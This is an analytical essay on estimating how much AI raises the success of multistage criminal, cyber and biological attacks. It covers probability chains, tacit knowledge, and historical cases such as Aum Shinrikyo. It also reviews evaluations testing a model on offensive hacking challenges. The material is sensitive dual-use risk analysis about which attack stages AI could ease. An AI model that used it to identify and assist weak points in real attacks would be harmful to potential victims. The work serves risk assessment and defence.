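The gang doesn't have to write its own program. Say it could also try to rent one from another criminal, with a 0.2 chance of getting something that works. Development then fails only if both routes fail. If a is the chance of the first route and b the chance of the second, and the routes fail independently, both fail with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The stage therefore succeeds with probability

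1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

which here is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The whole attack rises from 0.01 to 0.028 without any help from AI.

Anterola and colleagues apply this formula to breaking into a computer network, where an attacker can either deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw. They also think that acquisition and delivery in a biological attack each have several interchangeable routes. An analyst who assigns such a stage a low probability based on only one route will overestimate how much protection that bottleneck provides.

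The second route also reduces how much the AI helps. If AI raises the gang's chance of success at its own programming from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that development succeeds rises from 0.28 to 0.6, slightly more than double. When the gang had no one to rent from, the same help raised that chance fivefold. Schneier's thief, who could already bribe somebody, was in a similar position.

The formula overstates the chance if the routes tend to fail together. For example, a gang with no money and no contacts may be unable either to hire a programmer or to rent a program. The exact rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). If the routes have chances of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of passing the stage is between 0.2, if the first route works only when the second also works, and 0.3, if the two never work together.

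Repeated tries also work like extra routes. If each of n independent tries has chance p of success, the stage succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tries at development give the gang a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, at that stage and raise the chance of the whole attack to 0.065. More tries can bring the chance of the whole attack close to 0.1 but not above it. By then development is no longer the least likely stage, and the gang would gain more from help with delivery.

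AI can therefore help without improving any single attempt. If AI gives the gang time for ten attempts at the program instead of one, its chance of success rises six and a half times. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* makes a related point about biological engineering, where AI may help by reducing the number of rounds of designing, building and testing a team needs. Few published studies measure that saving. The paper cites a machine-learning method that did nearly 29 times better than a traditional one but took over 12 months to develop. Nobody ran the extra traditional rounds that would have fitted into those months, so there is no comparison of the two methods over equal time.

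How much retries help depends on what the 0.1 means. It could mean that every gang has a one-in-ten chance on each attempt, or that one gang in ten has a competent programmer and always succeeds while the other nine always fail. With 500 gangs, both versions give 50 working programs on the first attempt, so a single round of testing isn't enough to distinguish them. After ten attempts, about 325 gangs would have a working program in the first version, but still only 50 in the second.

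At some stages, a failed attempt also makes the next one harder. The gang can test a program on its own computers as often as it likes, but a failed delivery may alert the company, which would lower the second try's chance of success.

### Why averages mislead

Differences in skill cause a larger error when they affect several stages. Suppose 1,000 gangs attempt a simpler three-stage attack. Ninety percent are beginners with a 0.1 chance of success at each stage, and ten percent are professionals with a 0.9 chance at each. An analyst who tests the whole group on each stage separately finds an average success rate of 0.18 at each one. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.006 for the whole attack, but the actual rate is about 0.074 because the professionals are likely to succeed at all three stages.

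The true rate is 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.074, about twelve times the analyst's estimate. Following the gangs through the stages shows the mistake.

| | Beginners left | Professionals left | Share of remaining gangs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | |
| After stage 1 | 90 | 90 | 0.18 |
| After stage 2 | 9 | 81 | 0.50 |
| After stage 3 | 0.9 | 72.9 | 0.82 |

The first stage eliminates most of the beginners, so the gangs that reach the second stage are much better than average, and those that reach the third are better still. The conditional probabilities are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, and their product is 0.074. The analyst used the average for the whole population at every stage, but that average applies only to the first.

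The same mistake distorts estimates of uplift. Suppose AI makes beginners as good as professionals at the first stage and does nothing for them afterwards. The share of gangs passing that stage rises from 0.18 to 0.90, so a study of that stage alone would find a fivefold gain. But the 810 beginners who now pass fail at the next two stages as often as before, so the number of successful attacks rises only from about 74 to 81, or 10 percent. If AI made beginners as good as professionals at all three stages, the number would rise to 729.

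Anterola and colleagues account for this in their biological model by setting separate conditional probabilities for each level of actor, from novices to state programmes, since a team that clears one laboratory stage is more likely to clear the next. They acknowledge that their cyber model neglects the correlation between stages, so their published stage figures for cyber attacks may be wrong in the same way as the analyst's.

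### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*), asked which group, beginners or professionals, would carry out a successful biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes their chain of steps as running from a malicious or misguided intention to an idea, then to biological data, a living organism, testing and release.

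In their model, each actor has a level of power. The actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near one for strong actors. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors are very common and strong ones are rare. An actor's power is the same at every step, so actors who do well at one step tend to do well at the next, as the professionals did.

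Two kinds of actor are enough to show the main effect. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step, and one strong actor has a 0.9 chance.

| Necessary steps | Expected successes among 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes by one strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Every extra step cuts the weak actors' total by nine tenths and the strong actor's by only one tenth. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern. The likely perpetrator of a biological event would be a highly powered actor, even though low-powered actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, low-powered actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors.

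*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that making several steps of an attack easier in effect shortens the chain. It judges that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of seven steps in a biological attack easier. The paper is responding to the view that a biological tool must affect the chain by itself to add meaningful risk.

The arithmetic partly supports that answer. A step that AI makes certain drops out of the product and shortens the chain, but a step that AI only makes easier stays in. Four steps at 0.1 each give 0.0001, and doubling the chance at all four gives 0.0016, which is 16 times higher. A chain of slightly under three steps at 0.1 gives about the same result, so the doubling shortens the chain by only a little more than one step. The gain also depends on how much easier each step becomes, and the paper offers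 only a judgement, which it calls subjective, about whether each one could become easier at all. If the hardest step is among the other three, the chance of the whole attack still can't exceed the chance of completing that step.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that finding out how a new organism would spread in the real world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and that AI can't remove the difficulty because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. If so, only a highly resourced actor could produce a new agent capable of catastrophe, however easy the other steps became. Montague is replying to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says saw the many small actors as the bulk of the danger, though their abstract reports the reverse for attacks with many steps. The two papers agree that the hardest step is important.

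Montague argues for the size of that gap from general features of biology and does not measure it. He also argues that actors who skip the step would have to make up the missing effort at delivery or would most likely fail. His conclusion depends on that claim, because the ceiling would not apply to actors who could skip the step and still succeed without that extra effort.

### From one attempt to a year of attacks

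A low chance per attempt can still mean a great deal of harm if there are many attempts. Analysts usually write the expected harm over a year as

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If 100 gangs try each year, each with a 0.01 chance of success, and a successful attack costs its victim $2 million, the expected harm is $2 million a year. Raising the chance of success at the development stage to 0.5 makes it $10 million. If the easier work also tempts another 100 gangs to try, the expected harm becomes $20 million, because the fivefold gain in success is multiplied by the doubling of attempts. The extra harm from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Anterola and colleagues calculate this difference for each pathway and add up the results. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a longer version of the calculation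 with six parameters, starting with the number of actors who have the resources and intent, and including the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

The three terms can affect one another. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* notes that a more harmful attack may be harder to carry out and may also provoke a stronger public response, which reduces the harm. If professionals both succeed more often and pick richer victims, multiplying the average success rate by the average loss understates the total. The total also combines small attacks with huge ones, so a large annual figure doesn't show that any single attack would be a catastrophe. Most of the extra cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues calculate comes from large numbers of low-value attacks.

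Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* focuses on the first term and examines what limits the number of attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must stop them from carrying out 2,000. The paper proposes two kinds of limit. A *rate-limiting step* gets sharply harder as attackers do more of it, as when ransomware gangs run short of vulnerable companies. A *thermostatic effect* is a response to the volume of attacks, such as retaliation by the authorities once the attacks get bad enough. AI will therefore raise the rate of attacks significantly if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no important thermostatic effect is at work, and it doesn't help defenders as much.

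This is compatible with the product, in which help at any stage raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The product gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, while the institute's argument is about how many attacks a group of criminals can get through in a week. If a gang can write letters to 50 companies a week but has only enough people to negotiate with five victims, an AI that writes 500 letters won't bring in more ransom money unless the gang also uses AI to negotiate or uses the extra letters to find richer victims.

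The institute's examples follow this logic. It expects little growth in attacks that flood a website with generic traffic, because attackers need poorly protected machines to send the traffic from and profitable targets without protection, and AI doesn't much change the supply of either. It expects more growth in attacks that imitate real visitors, because attackers have to tailor these to each website, and AI can do that. It also counts steps that technical analyses tend to leave out, such as laundering the money, and criticises the Google DeepMind work by Rodriguez and colleagues for omitting them. Its predictions for particular attacks rest on a coarse scale that starts with models at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, so they are more out of date than its reasoning.

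In the gang example, the thermostatic effect can cancel out an increase in attempts. Suppose AI doubles the number of gangs from 100 to 200, and companies respond to the wave of attacks by training their staff, which halves the chance of success at delivery from 0.4 to 0.2. Each attempt now succeeds with probability 0.005, so 200 attempts produce one success a year, as 100 did before. Analysts will miss this effect if they increase the number of attempts while holding the other stages fixed, or if they count only the attackers' gains. Anterola and colleagues set the defenders' gains from AI to zero, and say that the resulting harm figures are upper bounds in that respect.

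### The dispute over long chains

The more stages an attack has, the smaller the product of their probabilities, and critics of alarming predictions have made good use of this. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), listed twenty hurdles that terrorists would have to clear to build and set off a nuclear bomb. If they had a one-in-two chance at each hurdle, their chance of clearing all twenty would be about one in a million, and if they had a one-in-three chance at each, it would be less than one in three billion.

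Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a mathematical model of nuclear terrorism in 2006. He also multiplied probabilities, but he grouped the work into a few broad stages, allowed for several ways of obtaining nuclear material and counted attempts over time. Using illustrative numbers, he calculated a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, and he stressed how uncertain those numbers were.

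Fairly modest changes in assumptions connect the two results. If terrorists made ten independent attempts in a decade, each would need about a 3.4 percent chance of success for the chance of at least one success to reach 29 percent. An attempt with twenty hurdles has that chance if the probability of clearing each one is about 0.84. Most of the gap between "one in a million" and "more than one in four" therefore comes from assuming 0.84 instead of 0.5 at each hurdle. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth for a hurdle that nobody has ever been seen to attempt.

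Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account and replies to it. Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. They should estimate each stage on the assumption that every earlier stage succeeded, and even those who try to do this don't change their minds enough. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Someone who had watched Trump win the first few stages would have had good reason to doubt their original view of the race and raise their estimates for the rest. Likewise, an analyst who imagines a group of beginners succeeding at two difficult stages should question whether they are beginners and raise the estimates for later stages.

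Yudkowsky also complains that people forget alternative routes, so a listed stage may not be necessary. Lastly, people like to give moderate probabilities, so anyone can drive a result towards zero by listing more stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. For example, the gang's acquisition stage has a chance of 0.5. If an analyst splits it into five smaller tasks and gives each a moderate 0.8, the product is 0.33. To get back to 0.5, each would have to be about 0.87, and few people can feel the difference between 0.8 and 0.87. Small errors in one direction also compound. If an analyst sets every stage a fifth too low, a four-stage product is 41 percent of the right answer, and a twenty-stage product is about 1 percent.

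Yudkowsky had called Jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) an "egregious" example. Jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities and found no important alternative route. He agreed that it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps succeeded, and that one has to guard against the tendency to choose moderate numbers. In an early version, his catch-all categories for "other" failures added up to a 75 percent chance of failing, which he then corrected. But he thinks the method is still better than guessing the final answer directly, because it makes people consider the steps and helps them avoid the overoptimism common in planning. Businesses routinely use it to predict what share of the people who see an advertisement will buy, and it works well.

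The advertisement example is a good argument for multiplying when data exist. A shop can count how many visitors reach each page, correct its figures every week and check the product against actual sales. Nobody could check Mueller's hurdles or Bunn's stages this way. Anterola and colleagues make the same distinction between cyber and biological attacks. Breach reports and tests on practice networks can at least partly correct a bad estimate for cyber attacks, but the historical record of biological attacks is so thin that the figures remain structured expert guesses with no outcomes to test them against.

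The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out the opposite mistake in its title. Someone who wants an attack to look likely can keep adding routes to the either-route formula. Twenty independent routes with a 0.05 chance each give a total of 0.64. Each route looks improbable on its own, but the total is correct only if there really are twenty routes and they fail independently.

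These problems affect some uses of the product far more than others. Estimating relative uplift needs the least information, since the other stages can be unknown. If AI raises the gang's chance at development fivefold, the chance of the whole attack rises fivefold whether the chance of delivery is 0.4 or 0.04. That works only if the same actors reach the later stages in the same condition, and the beginners who passed one stage and then failed the next two show how badly the estimate can go wrong. An upper limit on the chance of the whole attack needs only a good estimate for the hardest stage and a serious search for ways around it. An absolute probability needs every figure to be right. If the figures are guesses, the result reflects the guesser more than the danger, especially when the chain is long. Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical trigger for cyber attacks, but conclude that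 nobody can yet set a working one for biological attacks, because the estimates for the hardest stages don't exist.

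## What makes a stage possible to complete in one short piece of work?

The ransom gang's letter is an easy case, because one request produces it and a member who reads the language can check it at once. Most stages are harder than that. Comparing the letter with more difficult jobs suggests five conditions that a stage has to meet before one bounded contribution can finish it:

1. The result is information, such as text, code or a design.
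2. Everything the AI needs to know fits in the request.
3. Somebody can check within the episode whether the result is good.
4. Nothing has to wait for materials, other people or the growth of living things.
5. The result works at the handoff without adjustment.

The list combines points that different researchers make separately. No one has tested the five items as a set, so they work better as questions to ask about a stage than as a rule.

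### Where the conditions come from

The requirement that the result be information follows from Batalis's distinction between planning and physical execution. An AI can supply finished malicious software because software is entirely information, whereas somebody still has to make what a biological design describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists, several of whom said that uplift is especially hard to estimate when it depends on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge rather than on information alone.

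Whether a stage can be completed in one short piece of work depends more than one might expect on how much context the request leaves out. The best evidence comes from ordinary software work. METR, a research organisation that measures which tasks AI systems can do, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human test-takers and AI agents have much less context than professionals doing similar work in their day jobs. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment in which outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's usual maintainers on the same kind of problem. The AI's results in that experiment agreed with METR's broader findings only when the researchers compared it with the outsiders. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* adds that the tasks in METR's study tend to be self-contained, while real tasks are bundled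 together and hard to separate.

A gang member who asks an AI for a program that will run on "a company network" has left out most of the details that determine whether it will run, and probably doesn't realize it. If the AI has to explore the network to find them, the job becomes a sustained effort.

How well a result can be checked depends on who is checking it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people without some skill in a field can't judge whether an AI's guidance is right. She points to experiments in which AI-written laboratory instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Beginners can check code more easily, because a program that fails on a test machine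 usually fails visibly, and they can then ask the AI for another version.

A stage can succeed without any check if the result happens to be right, but an actor who can't tell good results from bad ones will carry the bad ones forward. The attack then fails later, when trying again may be hard or impossible.

Waiting is a separate obstacle, and skill does little to shorten it. Batalis begins physical execution with acquiring materials, which depends on how quickly suppliers deliver, and a failed experiment has to be run again. Attackers also wait on other people, as when a gang can't continue until an employee opens its letter. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book with her reply, includes an extreme example. One much-debated virus experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and the article reporting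 it was eight pages long. An AI that drafted the article would have done only a small part of the work behind it.

The handoff condition also comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She objects to the assumption that scientific instructions are universal. Users have to adapt a protocol written in one laboratory to the equipment and expertise of another, and they seldom write down their changes, so the next reader faces the same problem.

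Without the handoff condition, the other four would be too easy to satisfy, because an analyst can divide almost any stage into pieces so small that each is a clear question with a checkable answer. Someone still has to combine the answers, and each division adds a handoff.

### Three things called "long"

People call a stage long when it has many steps, takes many hours of work, or ends long after it starts. These often go together, but they don't have to.

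A stage can be long in elapsed time, amount of work, or number of steps. If the gang sends its letter on a Monday and nobody opens it for three weeks, that stage lasts most of a month, though it has one step and took a few minutes' work. Sorting 10,000 stolen documents might take a person weeks of reading, but it is the same simple judgement repeated, and an AI could divide the documents and finish in an afternoon. An intruder who types sixty commands in an hour, each depending on the result of the last, does little work in little time but takes many steps.

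AI changes the three by very different amounts. It can greatly reduce the hours of work, which are also what METR's time horizons measure. METR (2026) defines a horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate, and notes that the AI usually takes much less time than the human would. A horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for five hours, and it is even less informative about a stage that consists mostly of waiting.

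A stage with many steps is harder to complete because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes sixty steps about 30 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, the figure rises to about 55 percent. The ability to recover can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of each step.

Elapsed time is the hardest to reduce, because it depends on suppliers, victims and biology. AI can shorten it mainly by speeding up or removing rounds of trial and error, as some participants at the 2025 meeting expected AI design tools to do. Others replied that tacit knowledge, variable experiments and poor data still limit progress in biology, which makes it hard to make confident claims about the speed-up.

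### Three forms of help

The simplest form of help is a *finished result* from one episode. It suits stages that meet all five conditions, including some that take many hours, such as the one involving the pile of documents.

In the most familiar form of AI help, a person *consults* the AI many times and keeps track of the work between requests. For example, a gang member with modest programming skills might spend two months on the file-locking program and ask the AI 200 questions, each of which takes it a minute to answer. The AI doesn't need to remember earlier questions, because the gang member remembers them and includes whatever matters in the next request. The AI's work therefore consists of short pieces, even though the stage is long in all three senses.

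This is why an AI that loses track of a task after an hour can still help with a stage that lasts a year. The five conditions apply to each question instead of to the whole stage. Waiting happens between questions, so it takes none of the AI's working time. If a result doesn't fit at the handoff, the next question can address the problem.

But the person still has to handle everything that makes a long project difficult. They have to notice when something has gone wrong, which is hard when the result looks plausible, and describe the problem accurately enough to get a useful answer. They also have to choose between conflicting answers, do the physical work, keep records, and continue for months with nothing to show for it. A complete beginner may be bad at all of this, and noticing and describing a fault already require some of the skill that the AI is supposed to replace. The people who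 gain most from consulting an AI may therefore be those with some general competence who lack one speciality, though this is a guess based on the nature of the work, not a measurement.

Consultation is also only as fast as the person. It would serve an intruder badly if defenders were shutting off access minute by minute.

The remaining possibility is an *AI that carries the state itself*, as Google's analysts believe exploit_agent did. It does the noticing, choosing and record-keeping that consultation leaves to a person, so it can work faster than any person could and needs no skilled operator. It can also act directly inside a computer network, but in a laboratory even an AI with perfect memory needs a person or a machine to handle the materials.

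### A perfect set of instructions

Tacit knowledge is the hardest case for these distinctions, because by definition it doesn't fit in a request or an answer. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute, describes it partly as muscle and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor at the bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, following the sociologist Harry Collins, separates skills that people could put into words, though often only after somebody has watched them work, from skills that nobody can put into words because they are unconscious or too complex. Teams also have tacit knowledge, because a group that has worked together for years knows things that no member knows alone, and much of that is lost when the group breaks up.

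In the Soviet biological weapons programme, detailed written instructions were not enough to get a weapon into production quickly. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols, with samples, to a production site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Experts had written the protocols, which were correct as far as anyone knew, and the site had trained staff and a factory, but production still took five years to achieve. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the gaps in the staff's knowledge closed only when a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, expertise and local conditions took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

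The Soviet protocol was information, so it can stand in for the best finished result an AI could produce. It still failed when it was handed over, because it didn't and couldn't contain what the staff needed to know about their own site. They could find out whether they had followed it properly only by running the process. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, concludes that such a weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

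The case is weaker evidence about consultation, because a chatbot can answer questions and a protocol can't. The designers' visit looks a little like a long consultation, except that the designers could see what the staff were doing wrong before the staff knew to ask. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that skills often pass between people working side by side without either realising it. An AI that learns about the work only from the user's description can't help in that way, although photographs or video might partly make up for this.

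### Organisation and secrecy

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a bioweapons programme's success, because work organisation, management and social environment also shaped the outcome. Secrecy made all three worse by limiting who could talk to whom.

Eden and colleagues describe how this happened in practice. Central planning, political interference and harsh management led Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. The Soviet programme started about twenty years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved roughly the same. Good work at one Soviet site didn't spread to the others. The American programme had no unified management, was repeatedly reorganised and was a low priority for its government. Iraq replaced professional scientists with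 party loyalists. South Africa left its programme's director alone, and he enriched himself.

The faked results matter for the checking condition because a laboratory may have everything it needs to detect a failed stage and still report success if its staff fear punishment. No AI could have advised the managers well from those reports. The same would be true in a frightened or divided group today, since the person consulting the AI may not know the true state of the work.

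Scholars disagree about how much these histories prove. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book, asked how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its organisation was as bad as the book claims. He also thought the book never defined success clearly, and noted that the South African programme did produce the assassination weapons it was set up to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that some Soviet directors had managed to work around the system, and that by success she meant a weapon able to cause mass casualties. Her definition is reasonable for studying states, but a programme that fails by it can still hurt people.

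Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, pointed out that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failures are a poor test of any particular technique. The same objection applies to lessons about AI, because the cases can't separate the effects of missing skill from those of bad management. A small, well-run group might avoid some of these troubles.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons, and failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early part of that research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

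The cult had millions of dollars, about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and a biological programme led by a man who had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. But he had no practical experience of working with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought making chemical weapons was closer to following a recipe for somebody with the right training.

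The cult's way of working hurt its weapons programs as much as its lack of skill did. In its first attempt, the weapon had no effect in animal tests. A member reportedly fell into a production tank, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness. The cult carried out its attacks in 1990 anyway, and nobody appears to have been affected. Later that year the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its facilities. It started again in 1992 with a different weapon, and by 1993 was trying to mass-produce it without evidence that its starting material was any good. Its attacks with that weapon also harmed no one. Egert adds that the cult lost practical know-how when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

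Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a suitable starting material. He also thinks several further obstacles would probably have stopped it even with suitable material. In terms of the conditions, the cult twice passed a bad result from one stage to the next, although the warning signs were visible.

A finished plan from a chatbot probably wouldn't have helped the cult, whose trouble lay in carrying plans out. It is harder to judge whether consulting one would have helped. A chatbot that was told about the animal tests could have advised the cult to stop and start over, but someone would have had to think the tests worth mentioning, and the leaders would have had to be willing to listen. This is not very reassuring, because Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept.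 The cult also kept trying after every failure, and people need that persistence to benefit from consultation.

### How much of a skill can words carry?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Roger Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that analysts have put too much weight on tacit knowledge and that this creates a false sense of security. They identify the elements of success in a technical project that a language model can put into words, drawing on the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb and on past efforts to write down how laboratories produce viruses. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task in conversation. A Belfer Center paper likewise lists substituting for previously tacit knowledge among the things language models can help users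 do.

The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult technical work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology if Danzig is right that chemical work is closer to following a recipe. The conversations with the models show that their guidance was accurate, but accuracy is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts least. She accepts that some tacit knowledge can become explicit, but says that even error-free instructions don't confer laboratory skill. Settling the matter requires watching beginners try the work with and without AI, as a few laboratory trials have now done. The models in the RAND paper are two years old, and a more capable model might ask the user better questions, which would help with the problem of noticing.

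Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably object to judging stages one at a time. She wrote in her reply to the reviewers that looking at individual stages or isolated materials "can only produce a distorted picture" of an actor's progress. The handoff condition addresses part of this objection, but not the part about organisation, because a group can fall apart even when every stage on the diagram looks feasible.

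### A provisional sorting of the stages

The table applies these conditions to the four general stages as a first guess. It splits each stage into information work and physical or social work, because the two usually need different help. Each entry gives the form of help that could be enough if the AI's answers are good, whether or not current AI systems can provide it. Every entry is provisional until tested against evidence, and results from cyber ranges and laboratory trials could overturn several. The least certain entries are those for laboratory work, where the right answer depends on how much a beginner can notice and describe, and for exploring a network, where AI agents are improving quickly.

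| Stage | Kind of work | Example | Help that could suffice (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Information | Background on an organisation from public sources | Finished result |
| Acquisition | Physical or social | Obtaining equipment, materials or a contact on the inside | Consultation, while a person deals with suppliers and contacts |
| Development | Information | Software, a written plan or a design | Finished result if a quick test shows whether it works; otherwise consultation or an AI that carries the state |
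| Development | Physical or social | Laboratory work; holding a team together | Consultation, if the people can notice and describe what goes wrong |
| Delivery | Information | A deceptive letter | Finished result |
| Delivery | Physical or social | Winning somebody's trust over weeks; a physical release | Consultation; for online conversations, possibly an AI that carries the state |
| Execution | Information | Exploring a network and reacting to its defenders | An AI that carries the state, or consultation by a skilled intruder |
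| Execution | Physical or social | Negotiating a ransom; in a biological attack, often nothing after release | Consultation, where there is any work left to do |

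## How do analysts estimate AI help stage by stage?

The provisional table above sorts stages by the kind of help that could complete them, but it doesn't show how much AI helps at each one. Two research teams have tried to measure that. A Google DeepMind team looked for the phases of an attack that take the most money and labour. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, looked at how much AI raises the chance of getting through each stage.

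### Pricing the phases of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind compare their method to measuring inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a basket of goods, and they wanted to track the price of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves. They chose the attacks using records of past breaches and over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had recorded. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI.

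The analysts settled on seven typical attack chains: phishing (deceptive messages), malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacking a website's database through its input fields, exploiting unknown software flaws, and planting malicious code in web pages. The 12,000 attempts to use AI are good evidence of what attackers want from it, but weaker evidence of where it helps, since many of those requests may not have produced anything useful.

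To find the expensive phases, the team next drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from the breach records of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists then estimated the cost of repeating thirteen notorious attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the 2013 breach at Target. For each phase, they estimated how many days a median security expert at Google would need without AI tools, and added expenses such as equipment. The researchers priced the time at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

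| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The figure for actions on objectives depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, that phase's share falls to 11 percent and its average cost drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

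Cost can stand in for difficulty because work that takes an expert months keeps most other people out. But a cost estimate can leave out failed attempts. Suppose one of the ransom gang's letters costs $50 to write and one in forty gets opened. Each success then costs $2,000, but an estimate based only on the letter that worked would put it at $50. The survey also describes an expert who can already do everything, whereas a beginner might be unable to write the malware at any price. These shares are therefore better evidence of whether AI would let capable attackers do more than of whether it would create new ones.

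Cost savings also have a different limit from gains in probability. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with the average cost profile would still cost 64 percent as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. The gang in the earlier example had a 0.1 chance of completing development, so making that stage certain multiplied its overall chance of success by ten. An analyst who measures only cost could therefore greatly underestimate how much AI helps a weak attacker.

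### Fifty challenges for one model

To test AI on the bottlenecks, the team used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. In others, it had to avoid detection, or reach a broader goal in a small simulated network. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it solved 11 of the 50. It solved both of the simplest challenges, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. By type of skill, the results were:

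| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% |

These percentages match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, and those counts also add up to 11 of 50. If that is how the challenges were divided, solving one more would have doubled the score for reconnaissance, so the ranking of the bottom two skills means very little.

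Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did best at operational security because those tasks required fewer long sequences of error-free commands. On other tasks it used wrong options, invented parameters, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of a failed approach. They conclude that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale.

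That reading was fair in March 2025 but is now out of date. About a year later, another company's model completed a 32-step attack on a practice network. The 30-command limit would also have hidden some of that later ability, because it tests short pieces of work and leaves little room to recover from a bad start.

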